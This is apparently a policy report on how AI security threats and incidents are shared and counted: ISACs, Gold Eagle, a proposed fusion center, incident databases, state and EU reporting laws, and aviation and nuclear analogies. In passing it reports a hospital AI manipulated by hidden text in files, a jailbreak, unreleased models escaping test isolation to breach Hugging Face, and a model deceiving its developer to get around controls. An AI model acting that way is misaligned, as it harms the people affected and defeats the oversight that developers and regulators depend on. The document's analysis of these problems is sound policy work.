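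2. Analysts compare the report with others. If the hospital wants to stay anonymous, they take out its name and any less obvious clues. If only one hospital in the state treats severe burns, for example, a mention of burns gives it away.
3. The centre sends its members an alert with practical advice, such as stripping invisible text from incoming files.
4. If banks could face the same trick, Health-ISAC passes the alert on through the National Council of ISACs, where the sector centres exchange warnings.

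Anonymity makes reporting easier, but it can also discourage sharing. Denise Anderson, who runs Health-ISAC and chairs the council, described the early days of FS-ISAC, the centre for financial services, at a conference covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Banks were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing. FS-ISAC made the process easier, and once members could see who was contributing, they contributed more. This suggests keeping names visible among members and removing them before a warning leaves the group.

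Members sometimes send each other staff as well as warnings. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran attacked US banks and hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it shared its name with a large institution. According to Anderson, other FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it restart.

The labels usually come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a common standard in computer security.

| Label | Who may see the information |
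|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it directly |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

WaterISAC, the water utilities' centre, marked its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) TLP:CLEAR, so anyone could read it. The hospital would more likely choose TLP:AMBER, to keep other attackers from learning the trick. But a second hospital that gets the alert would then need permission to forward it to its software vendor, because TLP:AMBER lets recipients share with their clients but not their suppliers. The vendor is the company that could fix the program for every hospital at once. The AI developer,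 which could train the model to ignore such instructions, is one step further from the alert.

A shared monitor would also handle far more data than analysts can read, but the centres are cautious about automating their work. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality centre worried that AI analysis would break the "chain of custody", leaving members unsure where information came from. Health-ISAC is looking into narrower uses of AI, such as sending alerts faster and collating public sources for its daily reports.

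Health-ISAC could not calculate a harm rate even with a perfect alert system, because it wouldn't know how many letters its members' AI had read. It could more easily measure shared dependency by asking members once a year which models their critical programs rely on and publishing the totals. Many hospitals would have to ask their vendors first, which would be useful in itself.

### The American plan for an AI centre

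President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It gave the job jointly to the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As Cybersecurity Dive pointed out, this would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

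Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes a formal channel for sharing threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports tied to AI systems. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, said that a memo with several options was going through the government and that he knew of no timeline. He didn't want the centre to duplicate what companies already had, and he wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't later feel it had to create "a separate, parallel group".

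By then the industry already had its own groups. The Forum's members had been sharing information about threats for almost a year, and a private body called AI-ISAC had launched in Florida in October 2025. The Action Plan describes a separate centre with the same name, so a headline about "the AI-ISAC" could refer to either.

In March, the think tank CNAS (2026) still listed the government's centre as something the plan called for, and the centre does not appear to have opened since. Instead, on 14 July, the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that people find with AI. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run Gold Eagle. The executive order behind it, published in the Federal Register (2026), makes participation voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators.

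Anyone can report a flaw to Gold Eagle through VINCE, a website that Carnegie Mellon University has operated since 2020. Gold Eagle adds a new, separate platform that uses frontier AI to process reports, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It checks whether flaws are real and removes duplicates, so that officials can tell software companies and operators what to fix first.

It is hard to judge how much of the industry takes part. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that the government had not named the participating companies, although Anthropic had said it would join. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the arrangement included developers of open-source AI models without specifying which ones, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The White House (2026) promised "unprecedented"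 coordination, although two private programmes, Akrites and Athena, already did similar work on open-source software. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had oversold the programme but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle doesn't do an ISAC's job, because it takes reports of flaws, not attacks. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. The hospital might be able to report the program's vulnerability to hidden text to Gold Eagle, but it would have to report the leak of patient details elsewhere. If Gold Eagle logs when each fix went out, investigators could compare those dates with outages like those of November 2026 and start to test the theory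 that rushed patching caused some of them. They would also need to know who installed each fix and when.

The newest federal body is Trump's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It met on 12 November to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relied on Reuters. Members also discussed standards for how developers would report safety incidents and share security information. They adopted no rule. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat data was due to expire on 11 December.

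Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from the task force's public plans. Experts told Geller that this absence could cause the group to stumble in its dealings with infrastructure operators. Their worry seems fair, since CISA had been handling the AI-ISAC plan and already works with those operators.

### Whether AI needs its own centre

The information technology sector's ISAC opposed a separate ISAC for AI soon after the Action Plan came out. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or malware. A centre should look at all the threats its members face and help them decide which matter most. Sector centres also know how an attack on a hospital differs from one on a power station. They already discuss AI threats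 and exchange warnings through the National Council, and nothing prevents the government from sharing what it knows with them now.

IT-ISAC has an interest in opposing a separate AI centre, which could compete with it for members and attention. But its argument is convincing for ordinary attacks that AI makes cheaper or faster. A bank defends itself against a phishing email in much the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and a separate centre would split the warnings between two places.

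The argument is weaker when an AI developer has the useful evidence or the fix. Developers and their customers belong to different sectors, so a hospital, a bank and the company whose model they both use share no obvious centre. Developers can also see attacks that no victim has noticed yet. CNAS cites an AI-run attack that Anthropic detected through its own monitoring. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told lawmakers that companies needed "good and quick and sensitive channels" for new information about AI threats, Axios reported. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* describes an AI-ISAC as a possible interface between AI companies and national security agencies. It also mentions more modest options, such as using the Forum as a point of contact.

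The existing channels are also less settled than IT-ISAC suggests. Homeland Security has replaced the council where companies and officials discussed threats to infrastructure, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the new council lacks the old one's liability protection.

Another suggestion is to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that recommends this, with CISA in charge of protecting models and data centres. The designation would give developers a lead agency and access to federal services. The hospital and the developer would still be in separate centres, though, because the hospital would still belong to the health care sector.

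Some cooperation is happening without any new structure. The Center for Internet Security and OpenAI started a pilot in September with state and local governments and their ISAC, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Participants use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. Many local governments have fewer than five security staff, so they may well benefit. But the arrangement gives them a tool rather than information from OpenAI's logs.

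A reasonable compromise would be to give AI developers a seat on the National Council of ISACs, with a small staff to pass warnings between them and the sectors. In the hospital's case, that staff could ask permission to send the hidden text to the vendor and the developer, and tell the other centres once a fix was ready. This would meet most of IT-ISAC's objections and bring developers into the discussion. It would not cover secret intelligence, which needs tighter rules.

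### The playbook, the fusion centre and the open letter

CISA had a voluntary process for AI incidents before the Action Plan. In January 2025 it published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and foreign agencies. As CISA describes it, the playbook guides partners on sharing incidents and vulnerabilities that involve AI systems, lists the legal protections, and explains what the agency does with a report. A hospital could use this process to report the leak of patient details through hidden text directly to CISA.

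Some information is too sensitive for that kind of exchange. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center for classified information that would first cover biological threats. She starts from a dispute in June 2026, when the government made Anthropic withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for over two weeks because of what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak. Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks the two sides had to improvise because they had no shared set of facts.

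Companies would give the centre patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and answers, findings about what their models can do, and evidence of foreign targeting. In return, intelligence agencies would tell the companies what real attackers are trying to do, so that they could focus their safeguards on those threats. The centre would have no law enforcement role, and regulators could not use the shared data to punish companies. Companies and government would govern the centre together.

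Secrecy would limit how useful this is. Hersman expects few employees at AI companies to get security clearance, and only US citizens could. Suppose an agency learns that a foreign laboratory is stuck on one step in making a toxin. A cleared employee could be told this, but the engineers who build the filters might receive only a summary of which kinds of question to block. Such "tear line" summaries are normal in intelligence work, but from one alone the engineers would have trouble judging whether a filter was too broad.

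Hersman would also keep identifiable user logs out of the centre. This protects privacy, but analysts who noticed the same pattern of prompts at two developers could not confirm that one person was behind both, so the centre would be more useful for describing misuse across providers than for counting it.

The open letter of August 2026 was broader and less specific. In it, OpenAI and more than 130 other companies called on industry and the public sector to prepare a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. The letter followed incidents in which unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly caused breaches over the internet. In one, in July, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.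 Hugging Face separately described an intrusion by an autonomous agent, which was probably the same event. Understanding what had happened required both OpenAI's record of the test and Hugging Face's record of the break-in.

| Scheme | Status | What it would collect | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI-ISAC | Planned since July 2025 | Threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports tied to AI | Companies and agencies across sectors |
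| CISA's playbook | Published January 2025 | Incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems | CISA and its partners |
| Gold Eagle | Running since July 2026 | Software flaws found with AI | Software companies, operators, federal agencies |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Proposed July 2026 | Suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and answers, capability findings | Cleared staff in government and AI companies |
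| Open letter | Published August 2026 | Nothing itself; it calls for a coordinated response | Industry and the public sector |

The missing medicine from the hospital's discharge letter would probably fit none of these schemes, since no attacker was involved.

### How experts rank information sharing

Specialists in AI security rate information sharing highly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do, based on structured interviews and a workshop that refined the results. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society contributed. "Advance information and incident sharing" came second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI companies, but sixth in cost-effectiveness. A public hub of security resources came first in cost-effectiveness and playbooks for incident response came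 third, perhaps because writing a document costs less than building a trusted institution.

There were so few participants that a few different scores could have moved an item several places. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses that some recommendations could bring Irregular business, including standards for "red-teaming" (simulated attacks), which came second in cost-effectiveness. It doesn't list information sharing among these, so there is less reason to suspect bias in that item's rank. RAND, the research institute where other authors work, had independent reviewers check for bias. The participants were ranking ways to make AI more secure, so their scores don't show what they would think of pooling usage figures.

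### Arrangements outside the United States

Other countries mostly handle AI threats through general cybersecurity bodies. The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive requires member states to ensure that companies in important sectors can share threat information voluntarily. Agencies from the US, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued joint guidance on software vulnerabilities in July 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). Britain also has an AI Security Institute, which works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hersman would build on that relationship because she thinks a fully joint centre would take too long to negotiate.

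Australia has worked to address two common reasons why companies stop sharing information. Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, said in GovCIO Media's *Public Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge* that companies often never hear what a government did with their information or whether it was useful. Her agency therefore makes sure to tell them. Australia has also passed legislation to ensure that the government uses what companies share only for security purposes.

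## Pooling incident reports

A discharge letter that omits a medicine doesn't clearly belong in a threat exchange, but an incident register might accept a report of it. Registers collect reports of harm regardless of cause, though many cases are never reported to them.

### How a case becomes a number

Suppose the patient falls ill for want of the missing medicine. Five things have to happen before the case affects anyone's statistics.

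1. Somebody notices the harm and connects it to AI. The doctor may blame the pharmacy, or the clerk who sent the letter.
2. The hospital or the vendor decides that the case qualifies. If the doctor had caught the error in time, the AI Incident Database would still accept it as a near miss, but the EU's AI Act wouldn't count it as a serious incident.
3. Somebody classifies it. One scheme would file it by cause (a faulty update), another by harm (physical injury). Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database hosts several such schemes and has applied none of them to all its entries.
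4. The register merges duplicates. The hospital, the vendor and a local newspaper may each report the same letter.
5. Analysts look for causes and send what they learn to someone who can act on it, here the vendor and the developer.

Merging reports is difficult because it isn't always clear what counts as one incident. The bank's missing sum of money and the missing medicine came from the same update, which may have spoiled thousands of other letters, so they could be counted as one incident, two or thousands. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. Classifying incidents also takes judgment. When Mengesha and colleagues had three people judge which database entries involved injuries or damage from driverless cars, their agreement averaged 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model agreed with the people slightly more than they agreed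 with one another.

The losses multiply, so if half of the remaining cases are lost at each of the first four steps, about 6 in 100 are left to be counted. Mengesha and colleagues expect that cases are most likely to be counted when the harm is sudden and dramatic and the people harmed speak English and have the means to complain. Their example of a case that goes uncounted is a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it.

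### Two databases built from news

The best-known public registers draw mostly on journalism and differ greatly in size. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which at the time held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

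Most of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts as a separate incident. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories, and it groups stories only within a rolling four-day window. A court case that returns to the news a month later can therefore be counted as a new incident.

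Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for 2025 entries on chatbots and self-harm. The OECD monitor returned 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database returned 12 entries, which included six individual cases. Someone comparing only the raw counts would have thought the OECD monitor had found about six times as much harm.

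The smaller database's coverage depends heavily on what its main contributors happen to read. It had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84 percent of them, mostly after coming across an article in their ordinary reading. Both databases are still useful for finding out what kinds of things go wrong, and for setting a minimum on how often they do.

### What the law makes companies report

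Legal duties to report incidents should produce steadier data, because companies must report whether or not journalists ask. Three laws now impose such duties for AI specifically, and Mengesha and colleagues knew of no others as of May 2026.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
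| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has reason to believe, that one happened | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, mostly to national authorities | "Serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for major infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
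| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay | August 2025 |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The American triggers for reporting are very narrow. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it applies to only a handful of companies. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A risk is catastrophic if it could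 contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The death of one patient because of a bad letter would not qualify in either state.

The European definition is much closer to ordinary usage. It includes any death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. But it leaves out near misses, whereas the American laws include the deceptive model even if nobody gets hurt.

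The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, in areas such as hiring and education, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the start for high-risk systems, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect six days before that date. Only providers of high-risk systems have a duty to report, so even if Article 73 formally began in August 2026, it probably has little effect before December 2027.

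The amendments also split the reports between offices. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, while national authorities still supervise most others. If ChatGPT and a vendor's program both failed because of the same OpenAI model, the reports could first go to different offices. National authorities must immediately pass theirs on to the European Commission, so the Commission could link the two reports. But Mengesha and colleagues found no mandate for anyone to consolidate or publish the reports.

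### What California has to publish

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" on critical safety incidents, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. The law doesn't expressly require the state to publish this report, and individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The yearly report will probably become public anyway, because its entry in an online list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a link to it. New York's equivalent begins a year later.

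The California totals could miss cases in at least two ways. First, they cover only incidents that the Office has reviewed. Anyone can submit a report through the state's portal, but the Office is required to review only those from developers. Second, the state can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, if one is adopted, and that rule might not require them to send reports to California. The totals could then fall even if the number of incidents did not. New York's law avoids the second problem by requiring developers to send the state a copy of each federal report.

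Adding the registers together would risk counting the same incident more than once. One escaped model could lead to separate reports in California, New York and Brussels. Once the states have removed the names, a reader of the yearly reports couldn't tell that all three described the same event.

A number this small is also hard to interpret. If California's first report lists no incidents, developers may have had none, or they may have missed or withheld some. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. In New York, developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue will face fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face those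 fines.

### Forms that don't match

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the most serious gap in how the world handles AI incidents is the lack of standard rules for monitoring and reporting. Official and proposed report forms differ even on the purpose of a report. The European Commission's draft form has an open-ended question about what went wrong and leaves the root cause to a later report. The OECD's framework starts with whether people relied too much on the system, misused it or made a mistake. A third proposal, from the research centre CSET, calls for the technical documents that describe the model.

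The fields on a reporting form determine what a shared monitor could learn. The Commission's draft form has fields for the product's serial or batch number and its software version. When the developer updated its model on Monday, the hospital vendor's program may have kept the same version number. The hospital's vendor and the bank's vendor could then both fill in the form correctly without providing the information needed to match their cases. A field for the underlying model and its version would fix this, if the vendors know both.

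The end date of an incident is also ambiguous. The Commission asks for it but doesn't say whether it means the day someone fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering harm. Anyone trying to link a cluster of failures to one update would need to know which date each company used.

### Reading a trend from the reports

Mengesha and colleagues' framework separates harm from exposure. Analysts first write a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. They then look for a direct measurement of both harm and exposure. If they can't find one, they combine partial sources or ask experts for a range.

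The incident databases contributed very little on chatbots and self-harm. The team relied instead on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to estimated US users of all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's test results, the team estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total rose, but the share of relevant conversations with such responses fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent. Under the framework, this trend has a 58.6 percent probability of being "mitigating" and a 9.8 percent probability of being "escalating", with the rest assigned to no clear answer.

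The whole improvement comes from the team's assumption that ChatGPT answered badly 60 percent of the time until July 2025, then 20 percent, then 8 percent from October, and that every other chatbot followed the same path. OpenAI had tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the true share of bad answers was probably lower throughout. The conclusion may still be right, but it is mostly about OpenAI's newer models and relies on OpenAI's own grading.

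Driverless cars are a better case, because US law requires companies to report crashes and the industry publishes mileage. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, for which the team averaged two estimates, 49 and 68 percent. The crash rate falls with either estimate alone, to roughly 4.4 with the lower share and roughly 7.5 with the higher. Under the framework, the probability of "mitigating" is 91 percent.

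It couldn't classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In the yearly breach survey by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large financial organisations but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole financial sector. Verizon's contributors change from year to year, most entries don't record the size of the organisation, and the survey doesn't count how many of the attacks used AI.

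### What pilots report to NASA

Aviation has dealt with many of these problems for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for sharing the warning with other airlines.

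The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. So NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf since 1976. Bommasani and colleagues note that the reports are confidential.

A pilot who misreads a chart and descends too early can report the mistake to NASA. Analysts read the report and may phone the pilot with questions. They then return the part of the form with the pilot's name, which serves as proof of filing, and remove other identifying details before anything enters the public database. If the problem is urgent, they alert the FAA, the airport or the manufacturer.

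In return, FAA rules bar the agency from using the report to punish the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record it, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence as long as the pilot filed within ten days, didn't break the rule on purpose and has had no violation in the past five years. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but its operators warn users not to treat the counts as rates. The FAA knows fairly well how many flights there are, but nobody knows what share of events people report. Suppose 1,000 pilots report descending too early in a year with 10 million flights. That looks like one case in 10,000 flights, but if only a tenth of the pilots who do this report it, the true rate is one in 1,000. Protection from penalties also skews the mix of reports, because a pilot who fears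 a penalty has more reason to file than a mechanic who notices a badly designed part. Many reports also arrive through airlines' own safety programmes, so the total can rise just because another airline has joined. NASA's counts therefore give only a minimum number of events, and the reports are valuable for their descriptions of what happened.

The American AI laws lack this separation. New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the state's attorney general, who brings the cases for fines. Companies also worry that their reports will be used as evidence in court. Anonymizing reports would also be harder than in aviation, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment might identify the company without naming it.

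### Near misses and the risk of burying the serious cases

Bommasani and colleagues share the Frontier Model Forum's worry that broad reporting duties would bury the serious cases. In other fields, they write, overly inclusive criteria have sometimes risked drowning "signal in noise". They would start with a tightly defined set of harms, review the reports often and widen the criteria as regulators learn. They also cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably much larger.

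The best argument for reporting near misses is that they are common enough to reveal a change early. Suppose an AI program seriously harms a patient once in 10 million letters, while a doctor catches a dangerous error once in 10,000. After a million letters, the hospitals would expect 100 near misses and most likely no serious harm. If an update doubled both rates, near misses would rise to about 200, which is hard to overlook, but there would most likely still be no serious harm. This works only if near misses and serious harms have the same causes, which is plausible when a letter leaves out a medicine but less so when a model deceives its developer.

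Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for reporting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely use near misses to detect problems. Some researchers they cite would require reporting of all incidents and near misses, partly because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total.

Experience in aviation suggests that the volume of reports alone is manageable. A hundred thousand reports a year is about 400 each working day. If two analysts each spent ten minutes on every report, the first reading would require about 17 full-time staff. But developers' filters may well block far more than 400 suspicious requests a day, and no office could keep up if developers had to describe each one in a report.

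The Forum is therefore right about a single compulsory reporting system for all incidents, but near misses can be reported elsewhere. The laws could keep short deadlines for reporting serious harm, preferably with a threshold below 50 casualties, while a body without enforcement powers collected near-miss reports in confidence. Developers would need only to count routine blocked requests, not report each one. If the vendor's AI agent got into another hospital's records but stopped before copying anything, someone should record how it got in.

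## A standards body run by the developers

An industry can also collect data through a self-regulatory organisation that requires its members to provide it and can discipline those that break its rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set one up for the most advanced AI models, though none of its reported functions involves measuring how people use AI across the economy.

### What a forum can't demand

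Suppose an industry body suspects that Monday's faulty model update has damaged documents at hospitals and banks. It asks every developer how many requests its models handled for those two industries that week, broken down by model version. In a voluntary exchange like the Frontier Model Forum's, a company can decline to answer. Members of a self-regulatory organisation would have agreed in advance to answer such questions by a deadline. If one company's figures looked wrong, inspectors could examine its logs, and if the company refused to let them, the body could fine, suspend or expel it.

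The threat of expulsion is effective only if membership is valuable to companies. A company that loses nothing by leaving can refuse any demand, even one that the rules make mandatory.

### From a July essay to a planned Authority

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would mostly fund it, and the federal government would oversee it. The body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and AI agents for signs of deception. Developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis calls for independent experts on the board. His essay doesn't specify how many, but according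 to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wants them to hold a majority.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted something stricter, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a federal agency that could block a release from its first day.

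The White House considered a version with government involvement, but the plan stalled. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. 李 adds that the White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first. These explanations are compatible, and both rely on unnamed sources.

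OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The article gives no details of the body's structure. People who spoke to The Information for *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* said the talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September.

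Almost everything more specific comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, and its anonymous sources. They gave the tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. In 李's summary of the report, the Authority would:

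- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into working standards
- decide who is qualified to audit models and the companies that make them

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some. It also had not decided who could join.

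The rules on incident reports come closest to shared monitoring. To be useful for that, they would have to require every report to include the underlying model and its version, and require developers to report how much each version was used. Neither requirement appears in any account of the plan.

As of early December, the Authority does not appear to have launched. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation and proposed principles that include compulsory testing and auditing. OpenAI also wants binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements a week before the company confirmed the talks. At least two of the three founders therefore seem to want self-regulation either alongside a law or until one is passed.

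### FINRA and the force of law

The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists its main jobs as writing and enforcing rules, monitoring daily trading for manipulation, licensing professionals and resolving disputes.

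FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA disciplines. FINRA can demand documents and testimony, suspend a broker who ignores the demand and eventually bar them from the industry. Members must also regularly send it data, including quarterly statistics on customers' written complaints.

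The consolidated audit trail is the part of this system most like a shared monitor for AI, and it took government pressure to create it. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, partly because the records were scattered among many firms and exchanges. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the audit trail. When a customer's order passes from one broker to another and then to an exchange, each reports its own step, and identifiers link the steps so that investigators can follow the order.

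A similar identifier would prevent discharge letters from being counted more than once. The hospital's vendor could attach a random number to each finished letter, and the developer and the cloud provider could log the same number. Whoever compiles the logs could then count the nine entries as one letter and trace it back to Monday's update. No one could learn anything about the patient from the number alone, although anyone with access to the vendor's records could look it up.

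Finance also shows roughly how hard this would be. Brokers didn't start reporting to the audit trail until 2020, eight years after the SEC's order, and the trail has drawn lawsuits over its cost and objections about privacy. FINRA and the exchanges already had compulsory membership and the backing of a regulator. The planned Authority would have neither, and the vendors and hospitals in the chain would not be members.

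### The nuclear institute and its insurer

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. No law required them to join, but all of them did.

About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants visits each plant, watches people work and reports on what they could do better. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but its members' chief executives hear how their plants compare with everyone else's.

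Operators faced legal and financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Federal rules require them to insure their plants against accident damage, and the industry's mutual insurer has made INPO membership a condition of cover and uses the ratings to set premiums. An operator that left INPO would therefore risk losing the insurance its licence requires, so the law indirectly pushes operators to stay in the "voluntary" institute. Operators also share the cost of a very large accident at any plant, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run theirs.

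Peer pressure could still be slow. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down in March 1987. The commission had learned that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's leadership, and the company's president and chairman left in 1988. INPO probably had more influence over the company because the regulator had already acted.

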